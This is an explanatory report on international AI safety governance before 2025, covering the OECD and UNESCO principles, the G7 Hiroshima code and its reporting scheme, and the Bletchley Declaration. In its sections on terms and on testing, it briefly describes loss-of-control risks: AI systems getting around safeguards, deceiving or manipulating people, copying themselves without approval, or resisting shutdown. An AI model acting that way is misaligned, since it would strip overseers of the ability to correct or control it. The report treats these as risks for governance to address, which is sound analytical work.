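# International AI safety initiatives before 2025 and the governance proposals they produced

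## What the initiatives were and how to read their texts

Between May 2019 and December 2024, governments, international organisations and AI companies produced a first set of agreements on AI safety, without an overall plan. The agreements range from short statements of principle to a treaty, and the set also includes new public bodies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies, adopted principles for AI in 2019. The United Nations, the Group of Seven large industrial democracies (G7), the Council of Europe and a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 followed with their own texts. Nearly all of these texts are soft law, which means they state agreed expectations but create no legal duty.

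### Why governments treated AI safety as an international matter

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to, described many of the risks of AI as "inherently international in nature". It did not argue for this claim, but an argument is easy to make. A handful of countries build the most influential models, and people nearly everywhere use them. In a 2026 commentary, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, pointed out that many of the societies deploying these systems have little influence over the standards that govern them. A government in that position can restrict a product at home, but it can do very little about how a foreign company trains and tests a model. Good domestic rules also will not protect its hospitals from an attacker abroad who uses a model with poor safeguards.

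Competition gave governments another reason, because those that regulate alone worry that developers and investment will go elsewhere. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) describe regulators as seeking rules strict enough to protect people but not so strict that they stifle development. One of their examples is China, whose draft rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) covered every use, including research, and required guarantees that training data and outputs were truthful. The final rules of July 2023 dropped the guarantees and applied only to services open to the public in mainland China. Christodorescu and colleagues take this as a sign that the Communist Party would compromise on internal security to lead in AI.

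This is decent evidence that governments have this fear, but rather poor evidence that the fear is correct, because nothing in the example shows developers leaving strict countries. Google, which has an obvious interest in light regulation, also helped organise the workshop that produced the paper. The paper also describes the EU, which imports the technology, as using regulation to shape products designed elsewhere, which suggests that a large enough market can set its own terms. The fear can still lead ministers to attend a summit, whether or not it is correct.

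Which countries need to take part depends on which of the two reasons applies. If the problem is that most countries use AI built in a few, the countries that use it need to be included, and the UN is the natural forum. If the problem is competition between the countries that host developers, an agreement among those few might be enough. Governments tried both approaches. The United States, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, had long preferred to work through the G7, the OECD and other groups of like-minded democracies. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, partly as an alternative to the American approach, and stressed that it was open to all.

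### From ethics and rights to severe risks

The OECD's 2019 principles and the 2021 recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, come from an older concern with ethics and rights. People who share this concern typically consider systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. They ask whether such a system treats applicants fairly and respects their privacy, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

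After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, policymakers in Washington turned from the harms that people do with AI towards the capabilities that might emerge in the models themselves, according to Christodorescu and colleagues. Shortly before the release, the White House had published voluntary guidelines on fairness and accountability in automated decisions. A year later, President Biden signed an executive order that heavily emphasised cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical risks. At Bletchley, the governments addressed both concerns in one text. They repeated the familiar list of fairness, privacy and human rights, then singled out the most advanced models for their potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

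In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, fears that the new vocabulary gives cover to harms that occur without a bug or a hack. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI system rejects a job application for reasons that track gender or race. The applicant cannot see the reasons, so she has no evidence to support a complaint, and the company can go on calling its system safe.

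The example is good, but some of the claims he builds around it are weaker. He claims that the safety debate has hardly touched on transparency, yet the Bletchley governments explicitly affirmed it. Admittedly, they encouraged companies to disclose how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, which does not help the applicant. He also suggests that talk of safety had begun to dilute the EU's AI Act, but he compares the 2021 draft with a December 2023 press release, which is a poor guide to what a statute contains. Christodorescu and colleagues, who discuss the Act as published in May 2024, still place health, safety and fundamental rights at its centre.

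### Terms that recur

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and comparably dangerous narrow systems, such as a specialised biology model that could help design a pathogen. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 stops counting as better ones arrive.

That is the Bletchley usage, but other drafters defined the term differently. The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, counted only general-purpose systems, so their commitments don't cover the biology model. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the company's current best model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the work of Chinese and foreign contributors, extends the term to robots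 and to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. Because the definitions vary, it helps to check whether two texts cover the same systems before comparing them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers might ask a model a series of laboratory questions and have biologists grade the answers. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards with persuasive or deceptive prompts. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model.

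A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The developer sets the threshold and runs evaluations to see how close a model has come to it. A safety framework is the document in which a company publishes its thresholds and its planned responses. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gives an example of a capability that could pose severe risks, which is the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. Someone still has to decide how much help is meaningful and which test result would reveal it.

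Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The ministers at Seoul said a system might escape human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without approval.

Capacity building means helping countries with few AI resources develop, use and oversee the technology. For many governments, this is the main attraction of international cooperation on AI. It also matters for safety because a country without trained testers cannot check what a developer tells it. The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation.

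### Kinds of output, and whom they bind

Principles are political commitments, and a government that adopts them and then ignores them faces criticism at most. Declarations, which summits usually produce, have no more legal force, but signatories often state in them what they plan to do next, and others can ask at the following summit whether they did it. Company commitments are voluntary promises by the companies that sign them. A company that breaks one risks its reputation and may hasten the legislation it hoped to avoid.

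The most important kind of technical institution is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. A developer that refuses such an institute access usually breaks no law. Advisory reports do not bind anyone, including the governments that asked for them. UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to member states, which face no penalty for disregarding them.

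A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and a state that ignores it breaks international law, but the consequences depend on the treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that disagree about its meaning must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention creates no court and no fines, and any state can leave with a little over three months' notice. A text can therefore be binding but have very little enforcement. Domestic and EU laws, by contrast, bind companies directly, and regulators can punish breaches.

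### How soft law can still have effect

Nonbinding texts can still influence companies, partly through reputation. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government explained that it had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Once several companies have published, a company that has not done so looks bad by comparison. At Seoul the companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in early 2025. This promise is useful because anyone can check whether a company has published its framework.

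It is harder to check whether a framework is any good than whether a company has published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. A company that copied the best current practice of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Concern for reputation led companies to write the frameworks but has done much less to improve their content.

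The Seoul signatories agreed to publicly announce and explain any change in their approach, and to share some of what they could not publish with trusted parties, such as their home governments. A company can still weaken its policy under such a promise, but it would break the promise if it did so silently.

Soft law also influences technical standards, the specifications that engineers, buyers and insurers use to judge whether a product meets the norm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) draws on company frameworks to recommend what future standards for managing frontier risks should contain. Soft law may also shape legislation. The companies that made the White House commitments intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and by late 2025 legislators were using company frameworks as a reference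 point. Legislators can more easily require a practice when companies have already said they can follow it, but there is a danger that they will copy what the companies found convenient.

The Atlantic Council complains, with some justification, that governments and international bodies produce guidance faster than anyone puts it into practice.

### "Resolve to", "encourage" and "shall"

The quickest way to see what a text requires is to look at its verbs. At Bletchley the governments wrote, "we resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation". This states an intention without an amount or a date, so a breach would be hard to prove. They also wrote, "we encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency". This is addressed to others, chiefly developers, and places no obligation on them. The standard phrase in the Council of Europe convention is "each Party shall adopt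 or maintain measures", so a state that has ratified the convention and has no such measures is in breach.

How much a text requires depends on more than its verbs. The convention often follows "shall" with "as appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the state. The companies at Seoul used stronger language than almost any in the convention when they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. But the text is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

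### Dates, May 2019 to December 2024

Some of these initiatives gained members later. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, and by February 2025 the UK government had added more companies to the Seoul list. The participants given for the Council of Europe convention are those that CADE's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI* names as involved in it, which does not mean they ratified it.

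| Date | Initiative | Participants | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD members and some other states | Principles |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 193 member states | Principles |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | United States, later joined by other states | Declaration |
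| July and September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | AI companies | Company commitments |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | Declaration |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | G7 | Principles for companies |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | Chair's statement |
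| November 2023 | First AI safety institutes announced | United Kingdom; United States | Technical institutions |
| March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | UN General Assembly | UN resolution |
| May 2024 | Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI | Independent experts, with government nominees | Advisory report |
| May 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Law |
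| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Company commitments |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity building | UN General Assembly | UN resolution |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-members | Treaty |
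| September 2024 | Final report of the UN advisory body on AI | Experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General | Advisory report |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN member states | Annex to a UN resolution |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Technical institution |
| December 2024 | Resolution on AI in the military domain | UN General Assembly | UN resolution |

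## The OECD and UNESCO principles and the G7 code of conduct

Most of what governments wrote at Bletchley about fairness, transparency and human oversight had appeared in earlier agreements, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. The most important of these is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers adopted in May 2019. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities helped develop it. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group that includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The OECD expects countries that adhere to the Recommendation, including non-members, to do their best to follow it.

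### The OECD principles and the 2024 revision

The Recommendation opens with five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone actively involved in building, deploying or running a system. Under the principle on inclusive growth and well-being, they should pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, which most companies would say they already do. The principle on human rights and democratic values covers fairness, privacy and labour rights. Under the principle on transparency, AI actors should tell people when they are dealing with AI and, where feasible, explain in plain language what led to a decision. They should also give anyone harmed by a decision enough information to challenge it, which is roughly what the rejected job applicant in Deepak P's example needs.

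The fourth principle concerns robustness, security and safety. AI systems should not pose unreasonable risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The fifth principle is accountability. AI actors should keep track of data and decisions so that others can investigate them later, and should manage risks at every phase of a system's life.

The OECD principles also make five recommendations to governments: invest in research, build up shared data and computing infrastructure, adapt rules so that developers can experiment in controlled settings, train workers and support those who lose their jobs, and cooperate internationally on technical standards and measurement. Most of this advice is about expanding the development and use of AI, and a government could follow nearly all of it without restraining any developer.

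In May 2024 ministers revised the OECD principles, mainly because of generative AI. Their main addition on safety was that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or "exhibit[s] undesired behaviour". This comes close to a provision on loss of control. The ministers also added misuse, deliberate or not, to the risks that human oversight should address, and they extended risk management to cooperation with suppliers and users. But mechanisms for overriding a system need only exist "as appropriate", and the ministers did not suggest how to test them. A company could therefore claim to follow the principle without ever trying its off switch on a system that resists.

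### How the OECD definition entered law

The OECD's definition of an AI system has been adopted more widely than any of its principles. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. This fitted chatbots badly, because a program that writes an essay is not obviously predicting, recommending or deciding anything, and it may pursue objectives that nobody wrote down. In November 2023 the OECD therefore added "content" to the list of outputs and allowed for objectives that are "explicit or implicit". It also recognised that some systems keep changing after deployment.

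Legislators used both the 2019 and 2023 versions of the OECD's definition of AI. The United States Congress copied the 2019 wording almost verbatim into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. EU negotiators, who reached political agreement on the AI Act a month after the 2023 revision, used most of the new wording, and the drafters of the Council of Europe convention followed it even more closely. As a result, a company that works out whether its product counts as AI in one of these jurisdictions can reuse most of that analysis in the others. However, the definition determines only which systems a law covers and does not set their developers' obligations.

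### UNESCO's Recommendation and the regional texts

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI addresses similar topics to the OECD principles at greater length. It contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including gender, culture, education and health. In places it is blunter than the OECD text. For example, governments agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to machines. China and other governments that closely monitor their own populations also adopted these passages. The United States had left UNESCO and took no part in the adoption.

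UNESCO then produced two practical tools. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists both among the UN system's guidance for member states. One of them, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, is for countries. A government answers questions about its laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure, and gets a list of what it lacks. This may be more useful to a country with few AI specialists than another set of principles, but a government can publish the results without acting on them.

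UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment is for individual AI systems, and an obvious use is to help public bodies assess a system they plan to buy. For example, a city that wants software to detect welfare fraud would ask whom the system affects, what could go wrong, and whether the job needs AI. UNESCO can't compel the city to ask these questions or act on the answers.

Regional bodies wrote similar texts. The Santiago Declaration of October 2023, from a meeting of Latin American and Caribbean governments that Chile hosted with UNESCO, draws on the UNESCO Recommendation and calls for a regional council on AI. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published in February 2024, is voluntary guidance for organisations that design or deploy AI, with detailed practical advice on internal oversight. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, from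 July 2024, is mostly a development plan and gives at least as much attention to missing data, skills and computing power as to dangerous models. None of the three texts creates legal duties, and all of them cover frontier AI only briefly.

### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada wanted a standing body of experts as well as principles, and in December 2018 they announced plans for an International Panel on AI. It started work in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. Its experts ran projects on topics such as data governance and the future of work. The OECD had set up its own network of AI experts four months earlier, so the two groups' work overlapped from the start. In July 2024 the members agreed to merge the partnership with the OECD's work on AI, keeping the partnership's name and including all OECD countries.

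The merged body has kept its own programme. Its ministers have since listed OECD projects that include better data on computing capacity, analysis of AI agents, and wider participation in the reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's work.

### The Hiroshima Process and its eleven actions

The G7 leaders started that work at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. According to the *National Law Review*, they announced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the principles as headings and explains each one. It covers what the G7 calls the most advanced foundation models and generative systems.

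| Action | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess and reduce risks | Test systems throughout development, especially before release, with outside testers as well as their own |
| 2. Watch systems after release | Look for misuse, incidents and weaknesses, for example by paying people who report flaws |
| 3. Report publicly | Publish a transparency report for each significant release, including red-teaming results |
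| 4. Share information | Tell other developers, governments and researchers about incidents and dangerous capabilities |
| 5. Set risk policies | Write, disclose and update policies for managing risk, and train staff in them |
| 6. Secure the models | Guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders |
| 7. Mark AI content | Use watermarks or similar techniques where feasible |
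| 8. Fund safety research | Give priority to research on risks and to tools that reduce them |
| 9. Address global problems | Give priority to uses in areas such as climate, health and education |
| 10. Support standards | Help to develop international technical standards and use them |
| 11. Protect data | Manage data quality and respect privacy and intellectual property |

The G7 code's firmest passage comes before the list: organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Read strictly, this is a prohibition, but the G7 did not define a substantial risk or name a test for one, so each developer decides for itself whether the prohibition applies. Seven months later, the companies at Seoul did at least promise to write down their limits.

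The code's wording is also a little odd, because in several places "organizations commit" to something, although the G7 published it without any company's signature. The G7 presented the code as guidance to use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Christodorescu and colleagues nonetheless thought it stood out among AI principles for specifying who should do what. They quote Anthropic's statement of November 2023 that the code would inform its practices.

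### From the code to a questionnaire

The G7 had promised to work on tools for monitoring its code of conduct, and its ministers took this up in a declaration at Trento in March 2024. They then asked the OECD to find a way to track how companies applied the code, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD chose a questionnaire. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American policy centre CAIDP. The final version, with 39 questions in seven sections, opened in February 2025.

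The OECD and the G7 both address risk assessment before deployment in general terms. The OECD principles say AI actors should apply "a systematic risk management approach" to each phase of a system's life. The G7's first guiding principle is only slightly more precise, calling for "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and during deployment.

The G7 code puts the same principle in terms an engineer could act on. Under Action 1, developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, run them in secure environments and repeat them at several checkpoints. They should examine dangers including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

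The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* omits much of this detail. The main question on the subject is how an organisation tests a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Related questions cover outside experts, secure environments, and how test results lead to action. No question mentions biological weapons, hacking capabilities or self-replication, so a company can answer every question in full without addressing the dangers that make Action 1 useful.

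OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks and for a model's ability to act autonomously. More than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries tested successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. The report also names the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo, as partners. Under OpenAI's own framework, a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before development continues.

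These answers are informative, and a reader could check some of them with the partners. But GPT-4o was nearly a year old when the report came out. OpenAI's answers on testing include no test results and no case in which testing delayed or changed a release. They refer readers to the documents the company publishes with its models, which include some results.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers the same question with one sentence pointing to a section of its own website. Most of its other answers follow the same pattern. Readers who follow the link may lose nothing, because Anthropic publishes a lot about its testing. But this defeats the purpose of a common form, which is to let readers compare different companies' answers side by side. The company can also rewrite the linked page at any time.

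### Who has reported and who is missing

According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, thirteen companies pledged to report when the scheme opened. All thirteen did, although Amazon was six months late, and the total had reached 25 by the end of 2025. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French press report of June 2026, called this record modest for an initiative of the leading industrial democracies.

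The OECD launched a second version in Paris on 28 May 2026 to widen participation. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI now get different questions, and more of the questions have fixed answers. The next day, the OECD (2026) published a list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form. By late November about 20 had done so. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, were among those that had not. The OECD had only encouraged them to report by 1 September, so some may simply be late.

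The OECD had published 60 reports by then, from about 44 organisations. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea also reported twice. Neither Meta nor xAI is on the list, although Meta helped to design the questionnaire. French organisations, which were absent in 2025, supplied ten of the 35 reports in the second round, including one from the operator of the Paris metro. The list still includes no organisation based in Britain or Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency when the OECD designed the scheme.

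Chinese developers, by contrast, are missing because they are ineligible to report. An organisation can report only if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or adheres to the OECD Recommendation, and China meets none of these conditions. The G7 addressed the code to developers worldwide, but the monitoring does not cover the American companies' main competitors.

### What studies of the reports found

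The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Summarising the findings, the OECD (2025) wrote that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, and that large technology firms were ahead of others, particularly on risks to society as a whole. The claim about large firms is plausible, but the reports don't adequately support the claim that methods are becoming more sophisticated, because a single round of reporting cannot show an increase and the companies were reporting on themselves. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely and that companies often named EU legislation as an influence.

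*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is a more thorough study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two Washington research organisations. It draws on 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with some of the people involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, one focused on particular models, and ten mixed the two, so a reader comparing two developers may find that they answered different questions.

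Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures showing whether they worked. The developers of large general-purpose models sometimes gave less detail than much smaller firms, although they had the most to report and the staff to do it. The researchers attribute this partly to public scrutiny, which makes these companies careful about what they put in writing, and partly to the questionnaire, because many of its questions cover whether an organisation does something but not how.

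Fixed answers in the second version should be easier to compare, but they will not be more reliable. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true. Outsiders could grade the reports, as researchers have done with companies' safety frameworks. But according to Bogen and colleagues, a scoring system that a University of Tokyo team proposed to participants met with objections. Because companies can leave the voluntary scheme at any time, they have some power over how strict it becomes.

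### Whether the principles have changed anything

Sceptics say that principles change little, since anyone can endorse them without giving anything up. But the OECD's five-year review in 2024 concluded that countries were implementing its Recommendation and that the text remained "fully relevant". This is weak evidence that the principles have had an effect, because the OECD was reviewing its own best-known work on AI and was unlikely to find it irrelevant. Endorsements are not much better evidence. Cuatrecasas' *OECD updates AI principles*, a law firm's briefing, lists the G20, the EU, Japan and the United States among those that have embraced the principles, but these governments went on to regulate AI in very different ways.

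The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best evidence against the sceptics, because comparing it with the statutes shows that legislators copied it. They probably did so because it was ready when they needed it and because no legislature had to accept a rival's wording. Neither reason applies to a rule that would require developers to spend money or time.

So far, the evidence on company behaviour favours the sceptics. The big developers that reported in 2025 had mostly written their safety policies before the questionnaire existed, and their answers describe those policies. There is some evidence of an effect inside organisations, as Bogen and colleagues report that filling in the questionnaire can help a company find gaps, decide who is responsible for what and bring scattered policies together. This probably matters most for firms that had little in place, which are generally not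 the ones building frontier AI. None of these studies identifies a developer that tested a model more thoroughly, or held one back, because of the code.

The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for acting in a way that is "not in line with its submission", which could give a report more weight. But the OECD does not investigate, so someone else, most likely a journalist, a former employee or a rival, would have to notice the discrepancy. This gives companies a reason to answer vaguely, because a detailed description of their testing would give such people more to check.

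## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

Ministers at the Bletchley Park summit published a declaration on its first day, 1 November 2023. They represented a wider group of countries than the G7, including China, which had no part in the G7 code. The declaration concentrated on frontier AI, which the OECD and UNESCO texts had hardly covered.

### How Britain came to host the summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden at the White House. In May he had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and discussed AI with the other G7 leaders at Hiroshima. A week before the announcement, dozens of experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics and nuclear weapons do. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions all of this, but much of the press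 release promotes Britain as a place to invest. It covers new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, a European headquarters for the software company Palantir, and Britain's freedom to act faster outside the EU.

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) explained his approach in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He nonetheless refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted the government to learn to test models itself and other countries to agree on what the risks were. He also proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the one that assesses climate science.

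### The guests and the dispute over China

Matt Clifford, one of the main planners, had expected about 100 guests, citing the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people came. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 industry organisations and seven multilateral bodies.

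The invitation to China caused a row in Sunak's own party, when allegations of spying in Parliament had already strained relations with Beijing. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw it. The Independent quoted her argument that China treats AI as a tool of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) supported him, noting that China had both advanced AI and detailed AI regulations.

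The declaration contains almost nothing that China, or anyone else, could break, so Truss's point about compliance would be stronger against a treaty. Her worry about sharing sensitive discussions with a rival was more serious. The organisers seem to have had some sympathy with it, because they reserved part of the second day for what they called like-minded countries.

China's role on that second day is somewhat unclear. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening session, where his delegation urged a larger role for developing countries in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). On the second day, Britain did not list him among the participants and he did not appear in the group photograph, but his ministry later said he had attended the leaders' meeting. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting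 Even Though UK Did Not* (2023) offers several possible reasons why his attendance went unannounced, including his junior rank and China's refusal to back that day's agreement on testing models. The ministry would not explain the refusal.

### Who agreed to the declaration

Ten of the 28 countries were in Europe or on its edge: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea represented Asia and the Pacific, and Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates represented the Middle East. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries. The other four were Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States. The EU also joined as a body.

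New Zealand was on the list of confirmed attendees but does not appear in the declaration, while Chile appears despite not being on the list. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, after signing the ministerial statement at Seoul in May. In the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the responsible minister, Judith Collins, called the declaration an important agreement but announced no new safety measure.

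### What the text contains

The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI only by comparison with the best models of the day. It gave no test score or amount of computing power for deciding whether a particular model qualifies. That does little harm in a declaration, but a regulator deciding which companies to inspect would need a more exact definition.

The Bletchley Declaration identifies deliberate misuse and loss of control as the two main sources of serious damage from frontier AI. It lists cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern and adds that frontier systems could amplify disinformation. It says the dangers are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

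The United States and China both accepted the declaration's best-known phrase, "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the governments wrote only that there is "potential" for such harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". They did not estimate how likely it is or when it might come, and they did not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" at the summit about what the problem was. The declaration's wording let all sides sign without settling that disagreement. For example, a government that considered loss of control far-fetched could sign because it feared terrorists with a biology model.

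The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through safety testing and evaluations. They did not specify what should happen to a developer that neglects this responsibility.

The signatories' agenda for frontier AI has two parts. The first is to identify risks that concern all of them and build a shared scientific understanding that keeps pace with the technology. The second is for each country to write its own "risk-based policies", which should cover openness by developers, ways to measure capabilities, testing tools and expertise inside government. Countries would work together "as appropriate" while accepting that their laws and circumstances differ, so one country could license models and another could leave developers unregulated.

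| Wording | What it introduces |
|---|---|
| "We resolve" | Cooperating on the broad range of AI risks; deepening cooperation on frontier AI and extending it to more countries; supporting an international network of safety research; continuing a global dialogue |
| "We affirm" | The special responsibility of frontier developers; the urgency of understanding the risks |
| "We encourage" | Openness and accountability from developers and others about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities |
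| "Countries should consider" | Regulation that is proportionate and favours innovation |
| "We look forward to" | Meeting again in 2024 |

Everything the governments resolved to do concerns talking, cooperating or research, and they made no promise to require anything of a company.

### The separate understanding on testing

A smaller group reached the more practical agreement on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the agreement's backers as the EU and the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with several companies. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list, but no Chinese company joined.

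The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after deployment. The tests should look for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments also "plan to" share results, where they can do so safely, with other countries where a model will be deployed. This plan may be the most valuable thing to come out of Bletchley for a country that uses AI but builds none, although it depends entirely on the goodwill of the country that holds the results.

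British descriptions of this understanding went further than its text. In the statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says they agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released", and that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The statement contains no such promise from the companies and gives no government a right to see a model or delay its release, so the new AI safety institutes had to arrange access with the developers.

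### What the Chair's Summary adds

The summary is Britain's account of the discussions, and nobody else signed it, but it is the best record of ideas that the declaration leaves out. All the countries present welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead. Participants also discussed eight "more ambitious policies" and agreed to return to them at later summits in South Korea and France.

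Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law or regulation. One participant suggested that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and require it to pass through "gates" before deployment. Another proposed that governments test models early in training, when a developer has spent less money and can still change course. Participants also discussed limits on how often a system may fail, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

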